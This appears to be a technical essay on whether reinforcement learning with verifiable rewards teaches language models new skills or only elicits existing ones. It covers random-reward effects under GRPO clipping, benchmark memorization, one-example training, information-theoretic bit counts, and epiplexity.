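With random rewards, pushes towards and away from each answer should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues think *clipping* keeps them from cancelling. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers, and clipping stops these updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved more than about 20% in the direction of the push.

In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with a probability of 50% can drift up to 60%, where clipping blocks further pushes up but not pushes down. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible to reach, so clipping never limits its rise but still protects it from falling too far. On average, tokens that were already likely gain probability, and the model sharpens without any information about which answers are right.

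When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved scores, although some runs improved by chance. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same model and similar settings and found that scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs. They suggest that stronger models benefit because random rewards harm them less.

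However, their formula does not explain a gain. If *c* of *G* answers are correct, the average damage is *c*(*G* − *c*)/*G*, which equals the total push towards correct answers that accurate scores would have given. Random scoring therefore removes the whole signal on average, for both strong and weak models.

The choice of algorithm matters. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, left performance flat under random rewards, while GRPO and the related method PPO could raise or lower it considerably. In a simple test problem with no language model, GRPO also favoured choices that were already likely. The disagreement over clipping is about how the optimizer changes the model, and none of the proposed explanations depends on the random rewards supplying any mathematics.

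### Memorized problems and low starting scores

The model may have memorized some of the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without the rest of the question. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

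They then trained Qwen on new arithmetic problems made from random numbers. The answers were often long decimals, so the reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer. Accurate rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards did not help reliably, and rewarding the worse answers quickly ruined the model. With accurate rewards, the model also did better than the best of 16 attempts by the base model. That is only weak evidence of a new skill, because picking the best of 16 adds at most 4 bits.

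Memorization is probably not the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen stays accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers. Chen and colleagues also found that random rewards raised a Llama model's MATH500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. But that model had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and Chen and colleagues say there are signs that both its base model and DeepSeek-R1 had been exposed to MATH500, so the result does not rule out memorization.

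*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for the layers that retrieve memorized answers. It counts a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes much of what the study would need to show, since the model could also have got the question right by choosing a better method.

The score before training may also be too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score they got without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained model that is given a few examples in its prompt. Karan and Du raised the same Qwen model's score from 49.6% to 69.0% just by lowering the temperature. That is close to the 70.8% it reached after training with random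 rewards, although the test conditions differed.

A bad habit, a memorized answer and an unsuitable prompt all point to elicitation, since in all three cases the mathematics was already in the model. But the results with random rewards do not show that accurate rewards work only by elicitation. Under accurate rewards, Qwen's use of code rose, then fell as its reasoning in words improved, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign of real learning. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, accurate rewards clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

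### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem with its correct answer. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six benchmarks doubled from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

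Another of their problems, about the wind on a sail, shows how little information the scores can contain. The model wrote 1,024 answers at each step. After 1,860 steps, it had received 1.9 million scores and reached 74.0% on MATH500. But anyone who knew the listed answer, 12.8, could work out every score. The base model already gave that answer 6.3% of the time, so learning it supplied log₂(1/0.063), or about 4 bits.

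The experimenters' choices add a little more. Picking one problem out of 1,209 takes at most 10.2 bits, and picking the best of, say, 100 saved versions of the model takes at most 6.6. These bring the total to about 21 bits, plus whatever the model gained from the problem's text.

Even the 4 bits in the label were mostly unnecessary. Wang and colleagues removed the reward and trained for 20 steps with only an *entropy loss*, a term that encourages varied choices of tokens. The score rose to 63.4%. They also changed the label while keeping the full training method:

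| Answer that earned a reward | MATH500 after training |
|---|---:|
| 12.8, the original label | 74.8 |
| 12.7, which is more accurate | 73.4 |
| 4, a wrong answer the model could learn to give | 57.0 |
| A large number the model never guessed | 64.4 |

At least part of the gain came from better formatting. In one example, the untrained model repeats a meaningless word and never gives a final answer. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to fixing such errors, whether training used one problem or the full set. This helps explain why the extra 1,208 problems made so little difference.

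Before step 100, the model was already solving its one training problem, the sail problem, almost every time, yet its average test score rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. During those later steps, its scores on the sail problem carried almost no information. The entropy loss seems to have mattered more, because without it the model improved little after about step 150.

The effect was much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the sail problem raised its average from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on the full set raised it to 19.8%. Training on one problem can match training on a thousand when the larger set does little more than fix the same habits, or when neither helps much.

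### Short rules that cover many cases

The few-bits argument fails for skills that have a short description. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the larger with the remainder after division by the smaller. In the programming language Python, its main loop is 17 characters long:

`while b:a,b=b,a%b`

At 8 bits per character, this takes 136 bits. A table of the answers for all one million pairs of numbers up to 1,000 would take more than 2 million bits, even if common answers had short codes. Someone who saw only the test results might conclude that 136 bits were too few to teach the skill.

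The 320,000 bits in the mathematics run have room for more than 2,000 programs of this length, but the scores could not necessarily have taught them all. A reward can reinforce a method only after the model has tried it, and a model that wrote 136 random bits would almost never produce this program. In practice, the limit is the difficulty of finding a method that works, and the number of bits in the scores is a poor measure of that difficulty.

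A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. These 17 characters assume a reader who knows what a loop and a remainder are, and a base model supplies similar background. A model that has the background but has never combined it into Euclid's method still lacks the method. If it finds the method in training, that is teaching, even though the method takes few bits to write down. A single example can have a large effect for a different reason. Donoway and colleagues explain that it can rule out many candidate rules at once, which works only if the learner already has the right rule among them.

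The tiny adapters of Morris and colleagues leave the same question open, because their 208 bits are more than enough for Euclid's method.

### Skills that come from computation

AlphaZero, the game-playing program, started with the rules and played random moves at first. At each turn it searched through possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than its neural network alone would have chosen. It then trained the network to predict the moves it had chosen by searching and the results of its games, which improved later searches.

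The results of the program's games carried no outside information, because they followed from the rules and its own moves. Shannon's measure does not account for computation, so by that measure the program learned almost nothing.

*Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, also does not count the computing needed to run that program. The trained AlphaZero network has a short description, made up of the rules, the training program and the random seed, but producing the network from it takes an enormous amount of computing.

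Finzi and colleagues compare this with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short seed into a long sequence of bits. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so the sequence holds at most 256 bits of information for that observer. An observer with a realistic amount of time cannot distinguish a good generator's output from a million coin tosses.

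*Epiplexity* is a proposed measure of what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. It is based on the shortest description of the data that such a learner could use, which consists of a model and a record of whatever the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of the model, and the length of the record is a separate quantity called *time-bounded entropy*.

The model part can be longer than the rule that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which squares of a grid are on or off at the next step. An observer with enough computing power could apply those rules directly, but a weaker observer does better by learning about the shapes that emerge. These include "gliders" that travel across the grid, and they aren't written into the rules.

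School mathematics is similar. The answer to an arithmetic problem follows from the problem, so an answer key holds zero bits for a learner with unlimited computing power and is informative only to one that cannot yet do the arithmetic. A program that checks formal proofs needs no key. Its verdicts follow from the rules of logic and the proofs the model submits, so by Shannon's measure they add no information to those rules. A learner can still get better at proving theorems by practising with such a program, so a low count of bits from outside does not prove that nothing was taught.

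The limit of one bit per episode still restricts how much a model can learn about an unknown answer key from the scores, but not how much the model can work out with their help. Someone might be able to rebuild a trained model from a short list of scores, but only by repeating the whole training run.

AlphaZero is evidence that a learner can compute a new skill, but not that language models usually do so. Ordinary RLVR has no search that reliably improves on the model's own answers, and its problems do not become harder as the model improves. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, but Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may not help with a particular task, so epiplexity does not settle the question either.

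### Why a few bits can work quickly

Reinforcement learning may improve models quickly because its reward bits, though few, all concern success at the task. This is speculative, but it would also explain why the method needs a strong base model.

Pretraining teaches a model language and general knowledge through a loss on every token, so training on rewards only has to change the model slightly. Learning English from pass/fail scores alone would take far too many episodes. Programs that learned video games from scratch had a similar difficulty, because they had to learn both to interpret the screen and to play from the scores. Developers of language models often add *mid-training*, a stage of further training on text that resembles the target task. This raises the pass rate and leaves the model less to learn from rewards.

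The explanation fits the need for early successes, but fast gains are weak evidence for it. Most of the uninformative rewards that Shao and colleagues tried also raised Qwen's score within 50 steps, and those gains cannot have come from well-aimed bits. Before attributing a gain to the information in the rewards, an experimenter should subtract the gain from a run with random rewards.

A small remaining change doesn't have to be elicitation either. The model may have learned to choose better between methods it already knew, or learned a short new method such as Euclid's algorithm.

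### A verdict on one run

Suppose someone trains a model to answer questions such as "How many days old was this person on 1 January 2000?" The run uses 2,000 questions, each about a different person and none giving the birth date, with 16 answers to each question. The test covers 3,000 other people, and the pass rate rises from 2% to 60%. An adapter with 500 parameters keeps the whole gain. The birth dates are spread evenly over 32,768 days, so each one carries 15 bits.

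| Measurement | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in the scores | at most 8,200 | The scores cannot have supplied the birth dates |
| Base pass rate | 2%, against 0.003% for guessing | The model could already answer some questions |
| Size of the update | 8,000 bits | No other part of the training can have supplied the dates either |

Each question has one right answer, so 16 scores carry at most log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits, which gives about 8,200 bits for the whole run. Getting 60% of 3,000 such answers right takes at least 24,000 bits, so the base model must have already held at least 16,000 bits about these people's birth dates. If none of the test people appeared in the training run, the base model held everything the answers required, and the count is unnecessary. It is useful when someone suspects that the training and test lists overlap.

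The size of the adapter supports the same conclusion. It also accounts for anything the model may have picked up from the text of the questions, which the figure for the scores leaves out, because the adapter has to store everything the model learned.

The 2% pass rate is harder to interpret. The base model may have a 2% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case about 28% of the groups of 16 contain a success and training has many correct answers to reinforce. Or it may always answer 2% of the questions correctly and always fail the rest. Sampling 1,024 answers to each question would help distinguish these cases. Random guessing would succeed on only about 3% of questions in that many attempts, so success on a much larger share would show that the model could solve more questions than its average suggested.

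None of this shows whether the model could already do the calendar arithmetic. That arithmetic has to account for leap years, for example, but the leap-year rule fits in 33 characters of Python, or 264 bits. The scores and the adapter could each hold about 30 times that many bits, so the bit count doesn't rule out that training taught the rule.

The experimenter can test the arithmetic separately by putting the birth date in the question and giving the base model a few worked examples. If the model then answers correctly, it already had both the dates and the arithmetic, and training mainly got it to use them together. If it still fails in thousands of attempts, training probably elicited the dates and taught the arithmetic.
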